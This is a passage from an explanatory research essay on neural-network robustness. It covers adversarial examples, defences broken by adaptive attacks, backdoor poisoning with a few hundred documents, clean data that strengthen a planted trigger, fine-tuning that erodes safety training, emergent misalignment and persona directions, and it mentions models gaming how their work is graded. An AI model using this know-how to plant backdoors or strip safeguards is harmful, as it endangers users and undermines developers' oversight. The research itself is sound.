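where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has d = 150,528, and √d is about 388. If r is 1, noise with s = 0.5 flips the answer in 2.3% of cases, and its length is about 194. To flip 16% of cases the noise must be 388 long. The attacker needs a length of 1.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with s = 0.5 almost hides the picture. A chosen change of length 1, spread evenly over the picture, moves each value by less than 1/255, which nobody would notice. A classifier can therefore tolerate heavy noise and still misclassify a picture after a chosen change too small to see.

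The result is similar when each pixel can change by at most ε. The attacker moves every pixel in whichever direction lowers f, so f falls by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). The effects of random moves of the same size mostly cancel, leaving a change of about ε√(w₁² + … + w_d²). If the weights are all of similar size, the attacker's change to f is again about √d times larger.

A deep network has a curved boundary, so the calculation applies only where the boundary is roughly flat. This assumption is safer for the attacker's short step than for the much longer noise. The calculation still explains why a network can tolerate noise without special training, since tolerance comes from having many inputs and classifying ordinary examples correctly by a small margin. Similarly, random damage inside a language model does little harm because it rarely hits a critical weight.

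However, the calculation takes r as given. If training pushed the boundary as far from the examples as possible, the system would also gain much worst-case robustness without being built for it.

### Why training can settle on a fragile network

For networks with two layers, there are proofs that training can do the opposite. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied networks of the form

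N(x) = Σ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

where each term is one neuron, which stays silent unless its input wⱼ · x + bⱼ is positive. The sign of N(x) is the answer. The training examples all have length √d, they are nearly perpendicular to one another, and each of the two labels covers at least a fixed share of them. Any two examples are then about √(2d) apart, which leaves plenty of room between the classes.

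Vardi and colleagues construct a robust network for such data. It has one neuron for each example, and each neuron's bias bⱼ is so negative that it responds only to inputs near its own example. An attacker has to move an example by a distance proportional to √d to change the network's answer, and no network could increase that distance by more than a constant factor.

Training finds a different kind of network. The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky about the usual classification losses. Once a network of this type gets every training example right, further training keeps enlarging the weights, and the proportions between them settle towards a stationary point of this problem:

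minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i

Here θ stands for all the weights and biases, and yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1. Training thus tends towards small weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In a linear classifier, the smallest such weights also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. With two layers, keeping the weights small can conflict with keeping the boundary far from the examples.

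Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with d examples, where example i has the value √d in position i and zeros elsewhere. The first half are positive and the rest negative. Two networks with d neurons each give every example a score of exactly 1 on the correct side:

- The robust network has wⱼ = 2xⱼ/d and bⱼ = −1.
- The fragile network has wⱼ = xⱼ/d and bⱼ = 0.

The squares of all the weights and biases add up to 2d + 4 in the robust network and d + 1 in the fragile one, so the fragile network is the better solution to the minimisation problem. But without the negative biases, every neuron is close to activating on every example. An attacker can activate all the negative neurons by adding a small amount of every negative example to a positive one. A change of length 2.8 takes the score from 1 to −1 for any d. In the robust network, the attacker needs a change of length √d/2, which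 is 50 when d is 10,000.

The general proof follows the same idea. At any stationary point, each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of training examples. Vardi and colleagues subtract z = η · Σ yᵢxᵢ, which points towards the positive examples and away from the negative ones, from a positive example. Subtracting z can't raise the positive neurons' contribution. It brings any inactive negative neurons up to their threshold and then activates them, until the score has dropped by at least 2. With m training examples, the length of z is at most of order √(d/m).

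The same alteration z works on every training example, with its sign reversed for negative examples. It also works on every network that training might produce, because it depends only on the data. This fits researchers' observations that a single alteration can fool a network on many images and that alterations made for one network often fool another.

The proof covers only the training examples and relies on restrictive conditions. The number of examples has to be small compared with d (about √d if the examples are random), and training has to take infinitely small steps and continue to its limit. Experiments suggest that the result also holds with more examples than the proof allows. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on as many as d^1.5 random examples, and one small change still flipped every example with a score close to the minimum. At least 92% of the examples had such scores.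 Increasing the width from 100 neurons to 8,000 made no significant difference.

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extended the proof to new examples and much larger training sets. Their data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. They proved that a trained network classifies new examples almost perfectly, but that a change of order √(d/k) to the examples flips nearly all of the classifications. Another network of the same kind classifies the data equally well and withstands changes of up to √d/8. The robust network's advantage therefore grows with the number of clusters.

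To see where the k comes from, suppose an attacker pushes an example by a distance a in each of the k cluster directions. The effects on the score add up in proportion to k · a, but the directions are perpendicular, so the total length of the push is only a√k. The trained network is sensitive to all k directions, so the attacker gains a factor of √k. A chosen change has an advantage over noise for the same reason. The robust network is sensitive only to the direction of the example's own cluster.

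Frei and colleagues also assume few enough clusters that a straight boundary can separate the data, although they conjecture that the result holds more generally. Neither proof covers deep networks, so it remains uncertain whether real image classifiers are fragile for this reason. But learning a task does not always bring worst-case robustness, even when a robust solution exists and the network is large enough to represent it.

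### Other activation functions and finer labels

Fairly small changes to the set-up can remove the fragility, so it is not a general property of gradient training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, first worked out what the fragile networks learn. They followed ordinary gradient descent for a finite number of steps from very small weights, on clusters with exactly perpendicular centres. Each neuron ended up pointing at the average of all the cluster centres in its class. Such a neuron can tell the two classes apart but not the clusters within a class, and the attacker can push against all of those clusters together.

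They then trained the network on finer labels that named each example's cluster, and added up the probabilities of the clusters in each class to get a two-class answer. Each neuron learned a single cluster, and the resulting classifier withstood changes of order √d, the best possible. The finer labels didn't force this outcome, since Li and colleagues constructed a network that predicts them almost perfectly and is still fragile. Gradient descent must therefore have favoured the robust solution. The same training method can lead to either kind of network, depending on the labels.

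The proofs require a very large number of inputs, at least of order k¹⁰, but tests on real images agreed with them. Li and colleagues split the ten categories of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and trained one network on the two groups and another on the ten categories. When both classified images by group, the network trained on the ten categories was more robust. The practical benefit is likely limited, since ImageNet classifiers learn from 1,000 labels and are still easy to fool.

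Changing the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output, can have the same effect without any new labels. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced max(0, w · x) with

max(0, w · x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

When x has length 1, this is the old output multiplied by the cosine of the angle between x and w, raised to the power p − 1. Setting p = 1 therefore leaves the output unchanged. With larger p, a neuron responds weakly unless x and w point in almost the same direction.

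A short calculation shows why this discourages averaging. Suppose a class has K₁ perpendicular clusters with centres of length 1. A neuron of length 1 that points at their average has a cosine of 1/√K₁ with each centre, so its responses to all of them add up to

K₁ · (1/√K₁)ᵖ = K₁^(1 − p/2)

A neuron aligned with a single cluster centre has a total response of 1. With 12 clusters, the averaging neuron has a total response of 3.5 when p = 1, 1 when p = 2, and 0.29 when p = 3. Training should therefore favour single-cluster neurons when p is above 2.

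Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved that this happens for every p above 2. When the cluster centres have length 1, they are √2 apart, and no classifier can withstand changes of length √2/2, about 0.71. The trained network comes close to that limit without training on adversarial examples. A standard network fails at changes of length about 1/√K, where K is the total number of clusters across both classes. For 20 clusters, that is about 0.22. The proof assumes tight clusters of equal size, a squared-error loss, and small starting weights that are balanced between the two layers.

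In Min and Vidal's experiments, neither adding more layers nor switching to another common activation function made the standard network robust, so the change has to suit the structure of the data. It does seem to help somewhat in cases the theory doesn't cover. When they trained networks to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, larger values of p made the networks more robust and slightly more accurate on ordinary inputs. The neurons did not learn individual digits, though, so the theory's explanation doesn't directly apply.

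The robustness that such an activation function provides is engineered if the designer chose the function to resist attacks, even though training never includes an attack, and congruent if the designer chose it for speed or accuracy. Worst-case robustness is therefore possible in principle without anyone aiming for it, but the design would have to match the data by luck, and in common image classifiers it evidently doesn't.

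### Larger models

Size is the most obvious property that might make a network robust without anyone aiming for it. Frei and colleagues note proofs that a network needs many more weights to fit its training data smoothly, so that small changes to the input don't have large effects, than it needs just to fit the data. But their own theorem holds for networks of any width, so extra weights may make a robust solution possible without leading training to it.

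In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked language models of many sizes from two families on several classification tasks, such as recognising spam. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. Giving the attacker more computing power steadily raised the attacks' success rate, whether or not the models had adversarial training.

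This is quite different from what Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found for harmless variations in a prompt, where models' consistency closely followed their accuracy on a task. Both results can hold because a model that masters a task will probably cope with nearly all the ways people phrase a question, but an attacker can still try a vast number of unnatural phrasings.

Size did help once the developers used adversarial training to make the models robust. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples, although each example took more computation. At every size in the study, attackers gained more from additional computing power than defenders did, but Howe and colleagues thought that the trend might eventually favour defenders with very large models. The largest model had about 14 billion weights, so applying these results to the largest current systems is an extrapolation.

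### Longer reasoning

Another possible source of robustness is the long chain of thought that reasoning models write out before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, OpenAI researchers (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) attacked two of the company's early reasoning models while varying how long the models reasoned. The attacks included misleading text around arithmetic problems, instructions hidden in web pages the model had to read, and altered images. Attacks generally succeeded less often when the model reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero.

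OpenAI did no adversarial training for these tasks, and the extra reasoning was the same whatever the attack. If the models had learned to reason only to solve problems, this robustness would be congruent, and one of the few such examples against deliberate attacks. But the models had also received general safety training, which may explain part of the effect. Comparing them with a reasoning model that never had such training would help separate the effects of reasoning and safety training.

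Longer reasoning, however, helped much less against requests for forbidden information when the rules left room for interpretation. An arithmetic problem has a definite right answer, which a model can find despite distractions by checking its work. When the rules are ambiguous, an attacker can look for a version of the request that seems to be allowed, and thinking for longer doesn't remove the ambiguity. Attackers could also sometimes get a model to reason less or to reason unproductively.

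In a reply, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues confirmed that longer reasoning improves robustness in smaller open models, but noted that the original experiments counted only the final answer and assumed that the attacker could neither see nor use the reasoning. When they dropped this assumption, longer reasoning made the models less robust, because it has more chances to include something the attacker wants. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it, a chain of 1,000 steps will do so about 10% of the time and a chain of 10,000 steps about 63% of the time. This matters most for models that can use tools while they reason, since a harmful action partway through does damage even if the final answer is harmless.

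*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) adds that long, harmless reasoning can make a model less likely to refuse a harmful request. Longer reasoning therefore seems to help when the task has a checkable answer and attackers can only affect the input. The benefit is much less dependable elsewhere, and the experiments provide little evidence about attackers who design their methods around the reasoning.

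### Gradient masking

A defence can appear to work only because the attack used to test it was unsuitable. Most strong attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which shows how the loss changes as each pixel changes. If a classifier first rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere and can't guide the attack, an effect called gradient masking. The changes that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can find them in other ways.

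*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a network's gradients can become unusable to an attacker, and a general remedy for each. A step such as rounding can destroy the gradient, but the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation of that step. Randomness in the network can change the gradient on each run, but the attacker can average it over many runs. A very long chain of computations can make the gradient extremely small or large, but the attacker can reformulate the problem to avoid the chain's effect.

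They applied these remedies to nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the adapted attacks broke six completely and the seventh partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that didn't rely on masking, which helps explain why later work built on it.

Other defences failed both before and after that. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen defences, most of which their designers had already tested against adapted attacks. Defences for language models have also failed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adapted attacks defeated twelve recent ones, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had found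 attack success rates near zero for the majority.

This record justifies a good deal of suspicion of any new claim of worst-case robustness, especially if the robustness is said to have arisen without adversarial training. A network's gradients are probably misleading if an attack that can use them does worse than one that can't, if more attack steps don't do more harm, or if accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit.

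### A network of oscillators

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method, Oscillatory Predictive Learning, correctly classified 76.6% of CIFAR-10 images under a standard suite of attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8 steps. An ordinary ResNet-50, a common network design, scored 0.3% under the same attacks. The new network never trained on adversarial examples, and it doesn't clean up its inputs before classifying them. It took about 358 times less computation to train than a leading adversarially trained model.

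The network replaces ordinary neurons with oscillators, each an arrow of length 1 that can rotate. Every position in the image has 64 arrows, which start in random directions. In each of three rounds, the network turns every arrow according to its own learned rotation, the image, and the directions of the arrows around it. A layer then reads off the pattern the arrows have formed and passes it to the next block. The network has three such blocks. The hope is that if an attacker disturbs some arrows, their neighbours will pull them back.

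Before learning to classify, the network is trained without labels. It receives two altered versions of the same picture, for example with different cropping, and learns to predict its internal description of one from the other. This training alone does not provide robustness, since a ResNet-50 trained this way scored 0.2%. The oscillators alone gave 65.0%, and the two together gave 76.6%.

Because the arrows start in random directions, gradient masking is a concern. Habibi and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over 20 random starts in the main test and ran several other checks. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, where every test allowed changes of up to 8 steps per pixel.

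| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81 |
| Search without gradients | 81.81 |
| Standard suite for randomised networks | 76.63 |
| 100 repeated gradient steps | 76.10 |
| Images altered to fool a ResNet-50 | 70.59 |

Some of these results are reassuring. The search without gradients lowered accuracy less than the attacks that used them, as expected. Accuracy also fell from 79.80% after 10 gradient steps to 76.10% after 100. A version of the network without random starts scored 76.81% under the same protocol, so randomness alone is unlikely to explain the result.

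In the last row of the table, images made to fool a completely different network lowered accuracy more than attacks that had full access to this one. Attackers can use whichever method works best, so the network's true accuracy under attack is at most 70.59%. That is below the 75.3% that Habibi and colleagues list for a leading adversarially trained model, although the headline figure is higher than both. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower the accuracy further, and they don't present the comparison with adversarially trained models as like-for-like.

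The network without the label-free phase doesn't show this anomaly. It scored 64.98% under the standard suite and 67.05% on the images made for the ResNet-50, which is the normal order. Adding the label-free phase raised the first score by nearly 12 points but the second by only 3.5. Much of the apparent gain from this phase therefore seems likely to come from gradients that are less useful to the attack, while the oscillators' own contribution has so far held up better.

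All the attacks in the table used the same maximum change, so they don't show whether accuracy would fall to zero without that limit. Removing the limit would test this, but an attack designed around the oscillators would be more informative. So would images made to fool another oscillator network, because alterations usually carry over best between networks of the same design. The results also cover only small images. On CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures in 100 categories, the score under the standard suite was 50.4%.

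Even if the robustness is real, it depends on very particular settings. The arrows in the main network rotate in two dimensions. When Habibi and colleagues let them rotate in four, ordinary accuracy rose to 92.06%, but accuracy under attack fell to 0.03%. They conjecture that the extra dimensions let an attacker move arrows without their neighbours correcting them. They also report two other runs with two-dimensional arrows and identical settings, which scored 75.85% and 30.13% under attack. Unless the table contains a mistake, chance can greatly affect how robust the network turns out to be, although five runs of the main version differed by only about one percentage point.

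With four dimensions, a nearly identical network learned the task better but had no robustness at all, so the robustness is not intrinsic in the strict sense. The combined method also counts as engineered under the definition used here, because its designers chose it in the hope of resisting attacks. They did avoid training on adversarial examples, which is the computationally demanding part of the usual approach.

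## Corrupted training data and later retraining

Attackers can also interfere with what a network learns. Language models train on text from the public web, which outsiders can edit, and companies often train finished models further on their own data. Many people believe that clean data dilute bad data and that a model retains what it has already learned. Both beliefs suggest that networks withstand such interference fairly well without special protection.

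### The dilution argument

Corrupt documents, such as passages with typos, affect the training loss in proportion to their share of the data, so their effect shrinks as clean data is added. Developers train larger models on more data. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight, or 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. An attacker who needed to control 0.1% of those tokens, a share used in earlier research, would have to plant about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. By this argument, large models are hard to corrupt even though nobody designed them to be.

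Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of corrupt documents or on their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 corrupt documents through the data. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice as much text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The corrupt documents were meant to implant a backdoor, so that the model would write gibberish only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. The researchers counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a success.

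One hundred corrupted documents were not enough, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. If only the share mattered, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 documents for the same effect. Souly and colleagues found a similar result in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. They implanted a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the backdoor's success.

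Dilution probably fails here because clean documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them gives the model no evidence against the planted response. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution that does occur. Dilution should work better against accidental errors, such as a wrong date, because correct documents contradict them. A backdoored model is another case where average performance is misleading, since it behaves normally on nearly every prompt.

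These experiments implanted simple behaviours. The backdoors added during pretraining made a model either produce gibberish or switch from English to German, and the one that suppressed refusals was added during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic safety training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. When they continued pretraining on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the corrupt documents.

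### Clean data that strengthen the corruption

Adding clean data can bring out an unwanted behaviour that the corrupted data alone didn't produce. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 answers that contained only lists of numbers and trained a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture gave 72% of its answers in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it didn't.

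Training for the same number of steps on the original 5,000 lists had no such effect, and training on twenty times as many of these lists produced at most 4% German answers. Neither more training nor more corrupt data therefore explains the effect of the clean lists.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Two features of the corrupt examples could account for the German: the task of continuing a list, and the name. Let t be the weight that training gives to the task and g the weight it gives to the name. Their result is the same as minimising

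n_p · (1 − t − g)² + (a + q · n_c) · t² + c · g²

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of corrupt and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean tasks match the corrupt ones. The constants a and c are the costs of moving away from the original model. A name is a small part of a prompt, so a link to the name needs a larger change than a link to the task, and c is much larger than a. The solution for the name is

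g = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c) )

With 5,000 corrupt examples and the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, g is 0.03 without clean data. In that case, training links the German to number lists, and nobody notices because ordinary conversations don't involve them. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, g rises to 0.76, because the clean lists rule out the task as the explanation for the German and leave only the name.

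The same thing happened in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The researchers put a white patch on some digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The model then classified 9.8% of patched digits from other classes as 7. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled examples from the other classes lowered it to 6.2%.

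In a third experiment, the corrupt examples showed a model gaming the way its work was graded, under a system prompt that asked it to. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned (broadly harmful or malicious) answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate was 15.7% when four-fifths of the training examples were clean answers to similar tasks, and 6.0% when the clean examples were mathematics problems instead.

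The evidence comes from small models, and the regression model doesn't explain all of it. Gemma-3-4b, for example, learned the German backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 corrupt examples. Dilution also works in some cases. Clarke and colleagues cite a study in which replacing a quarter of the data with unbiased examples almost stopped a trait from passing between models. Clean data can therefore weaken a corruption, have no effect on it or strengthen it, depending on what the model can learn from the clean data about the trigger. Developers can't count on dilution to protect a model, and testing suspicious data alone may miss the effect it has when mixed with other data.

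### Elasticity

A model might still resist change if bad data get through or someone deliberately retrains it. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models do resist, but that they mostly keep what they learned in pretraining and easily lose safety training, which comes later and uses far less data. They call this elasticity.

Their argument treats a language model as a tool for compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a model with a lower loss compresses better. Suppose that a model of limited size has to compress three datasets together: a huge pretraining set D₁, a smaller safety set D₂ and a still smaller set D₃ from some later fine-tuning. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both of the others less well. Ji and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor,

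(rate of loss on D₂) / (rate of loss on D₁) ≈ |D₁| / |D₂|

If the pretraining set is 10,000 times larger than the safety set, safety deteriorates about 10,000 times faster. The datasets are like two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, and the weaker spring, which represents the safety set, stretches further.

The proof assumes that the frequencies in each dataset follow a particular distribution and that the model learns all three sets jointly. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and often includes no pretraining data, so nothing in the procedure ensures that D₁'s size protects it. The theorem is better read as a reason to expect elasticity in fine-tuned models than as proof of it.

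In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning. They trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the closest losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so this is only indirect evidence of a tendency to return towards the original model.

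In a second, more direct experiment, they trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. More safe examples made the models safer at first, but their safety then fell faster during the unsafe training and ended up lower. After the steep initial drop, the decline levelled off. The results were similar when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. Having further to fall doesn't explain why the models that started with higher scores finished below the others.

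The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models, which ranged from 0.5 to 4 to 7 billion weights. It was also steeper in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text, between 2 and 3 trillion tokens. Ji and colleagues conclude that elasticity grows with both model size and the amount of pretraining. However, Springer and colleagues found that long pretraining makes small models more sensitive to random weight changes, so the longer-trained TinyLlama versions may instead be easier to disturb in any direction. Training on unsafe examples can't distinguish the two explanations, because it pushes a model in the same direction as elasticity would.

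### Ordinary fine-tuning

Harmless data provide a better test, since they don't obviously push towards unsafe answers. Ji and colleagues cite studies in which such data also weakened safety training. One of these, by Qi and others, refers in its title to compromised safety "even when users do not intend to". The weakening could reflect elasticity, but it could also reflect plain forgetting, in which safe behaviour fades because nothing in the new data calls for it.

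Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured whether the first step of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B would shift probability from an aligned answer towards a misaligned one on a set of unrelated questions. A step on ordinary chat did so slightly more (a cosine of 0.023) than a step on code with security holes (0.019). A step on code after Nadaf had broken its link to the prompts did so even more (0.032), while a random change to the weights had practically no effect. At this stage, training on almost any text seems to weaken the model's alignment a little, and the harmfulness of the text explains only a small part of the effect.

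The effect also appeared in the model's answers after 375 steps. The original model gave no misaligned answers. Models trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and models trained on the same kind of code presented as teaching material did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. These rates are small and come from a single model, but presenting the code as teaching material evidently did not prevent misalignment.

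### Limits on the spread of bad behaviour

Training on narrowly harmful data can do more damage. After Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found this effect, known as emergent misalignment, under many other conditions, including reinforcement learning. According to Nadaf, Betley's team saw misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% on a broader set of 48, so most answers were still acceptable.

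*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the spread of misalignment is limited in large part by distance from the harmful training data. They measured how far each test question was from the centre of that data in the original model's activations. The further away the question was, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. This limit arises without being designed, but it protects a model only on topics unlike the harmful data. Nadaf's results fit this, since a fixed amount of bad data caused more misalignment when it covered four subjects instead of one.

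The way models represent character may also limit the damage from corrupted training data. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy and become active before the model starts its response. *Intrinsic Guardrails*, by Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, mapped such directions using personality profiles from psychology and found that their arrangement changed little after harmful fine-tuning. Removing either the "evil" direction or a more general direction for good and bad social qualities raised misalignment above 40%, while amplifying them brought it below 3%. Directions taken from the model before the harmful training worked on the corrupted versions without adjustment.

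Perhaps a model behaves better with more of an "evil" direction because the direction works as a scale that separates good conduct from bad, so that removing it removes the distinction. Other experiments are harder to reconcile with a guardrail, and suggest that structures of this kind can produce misalignment as well as restrain it. Nadaf blocked a small group of persona directions throughout fine-tuning, and misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. However, blocking them during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour, so this differs from removing a direction in a model that has already learned that behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that suppressing one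 feature in a misaligned Gemma 2 model reduced misaligned answers from 27.5% to 0.4%.

Researchers also disagree about how stable these traits and directions are. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) found that harmful fine-tuning made models from four families play assigned characters more crudely and less consistently. The overall arrangement of traits could survive this while the finer distinctions disappear. Li and colleagues extracted misalignment directions from fine-tuned models and found that those from medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. A direction that restrains one kind of harmful training may therefore have no effect, or do harm, after another kind.

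Amplifying a direction is a deliberate intervention, so only the removal experiment is evidence about unengineered robustness. It suggests that the corrupted models would have been worse without a structure that nobody had designed to resist fine-tuning. But Aneja and colleagues extracted their directions from a model that already had instruction training, which may have created or strengthened them. In that case the robustness is congruent, a side effect of training the model to give good answers.

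### Which state to preserve

When bits are flipped or photographs are noisy, everyone agrees that the undisturbed network is the one to keep. There is no such agreement about later training, which may be an attack, a repair or a routine update. Suppose a model refuses 20% of harmful requests after pretraining, 95% after safety training and 40% after a small amount of further fine-tuning. Someone who wants the safe model will call it fragile, because it lost more than half of its refusals. But the same result looks like considerable resilience when measured against the pretrained model, because fine-tuning reversed 55 of the 75 percentage points that safety training had added.

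Resistance to change thus preserves whatever the model learned first or most thoroughly, whether good or bad. It would help a safe model withstand corrupt data, but it would also help a backdoor survive safety training. Souly and colleagues cite a study in which backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models. Elasticity can also help or harm, and would be useful in a model that learned good habits in pretraining and was then trained on a bad dataset. Resistance to steering while a model runs raises the same difficulty.

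Developers may also want a model to return to an earlier state. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore alignment in a model with emergent misalignment. This repair may have been easy for the same reason that safety training is easy to undo. But the recovery may be less complete than it looks from the model's answers to ordinary questions. Clarke and colleagues describe experiments by Dubiński and others in which further training on harmless data removed the misalignment on ordinary prompts, but it came back when a prompt resembled the original harmful data.

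## Whether the property belongs to the component or to its setting

A repaired model can return to its old fault on certain prompts, and a tissue classifier can do worse with a new scanner. In both cases the weights stay the same and only the setting changes, so it is not obvious that a component can be robust by itself. Philosophers have debated a very similar question about the fragility of glass.

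### Fragile glasses and door keys

Fragility is the philosophers' standard example of a disposition, a property that concerns what a thing would do under certain conditions. A glass that is never dropped is still fragile. Robustness is a disposition too, because a network can be robust to flipped bits even if none of its bits ever flip.

Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, held that two exact internal duplicates, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. He therefore rejected the obvious definition of a fragile glass as one that would break if struck. In his example, a sorcerer is fond of one glass and will instantly cast a spell to make it unbreakable if anyone strikes it. The glass would not break when struck, but the sorcerer has not yet done anything to it, and it is exactly like every other glass from the same production line. Lewis concluded that it is as fragile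 as the others and that the protection comes from the sorcerer.

Error-correcting memory repairs many flipped bits before a neural network uses them, much as the sorcerer in Lewis's example stands ready to protect a fragile glass. Huang and colleagues point out that some graphics processors lack full error correction, and on those the same flip can reach an identical network unrepaired. By Lewis's principle that exact duplicates under the same laws have the same dispositions, the protection belongs to the memory. Self-repair is different, because the layers that compensate are part of the network and stay with it when it moves to other hardware.

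Lewis's principle has many supporters, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as refuted. One apparent counterexample is Sydney Shoemaker's door key, which can open his front door but loses this ability if someone changes the lock, although the key itself hasn't changed. Defenders reply that the key's only relevant disposition is to open locks of a certain type, which it keeps. Jennifer McKitrick argues that this reply fails, and that weight, visibility and vulnerability also depend on a thing's surroundings. Vulnerability is an awkward example for the view that robustness is internal, since being robust is close to not being vulnerable.

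The defenders' reply is useful to engineers whether or not it succeeds as philosophy. Working at a particular hospital is like a key's power to open Shoemaker's door, and a classifier can lose that property overnight. Staying accurate when the stain is up to 20% darker is more like the power to open a type of lock. That property is not tied to a particular place, so a laboratory can measure it and any hospital can check whether its slides fall within the range. A robustness claim therefore depends much less on the setting when it states the class of perturbations.

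### Identical weights in two formats

Lewis's principle suggests a test. If two components are duplicates and one tolerates a disturbance better, the difference must come from something outside them.

A network's tolerance of flipped bits depends partly on the number format that stores its weights, so it is not a property of the weights alone. Suppose every weight in a network has exactly the same value in float16 and bfloat16, and one copy of the network is stored in each format. The two copies give the same answers as long as the rest of the arithmetic is the same. But flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to 32,768 in the float16 copy and to about 1.7 × 10³⁸ in the bfloat16 copy.

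The component must include whatever the perturbation acts on and everything that carries its effect through to the measured performance. For bit flips, this includes the storage format, because a weight has bits only once it is stored. The format doesn't matter when a weight is set to zero, because copies stored in two different formats then hold the same value and will respond alike. For reworded questions, the component includes the rest of the prompt and the rule for choosing tokens, and for resistance to later training it includes the optimiser and its settings.

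Taken too far, this rule would make any property belong to the component, since one could keep counting more of the surroundings as part of it. The component can reasonably be limited to what a user receives and keeps unchanged. A company that downloads a float16 model and runs it in float16 gets the tolerance that comes with the format, but not the error correction of the developer's machines. It loses that tolerance if it converts the weights to bfloat16.

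### Safety as a property of whole systems

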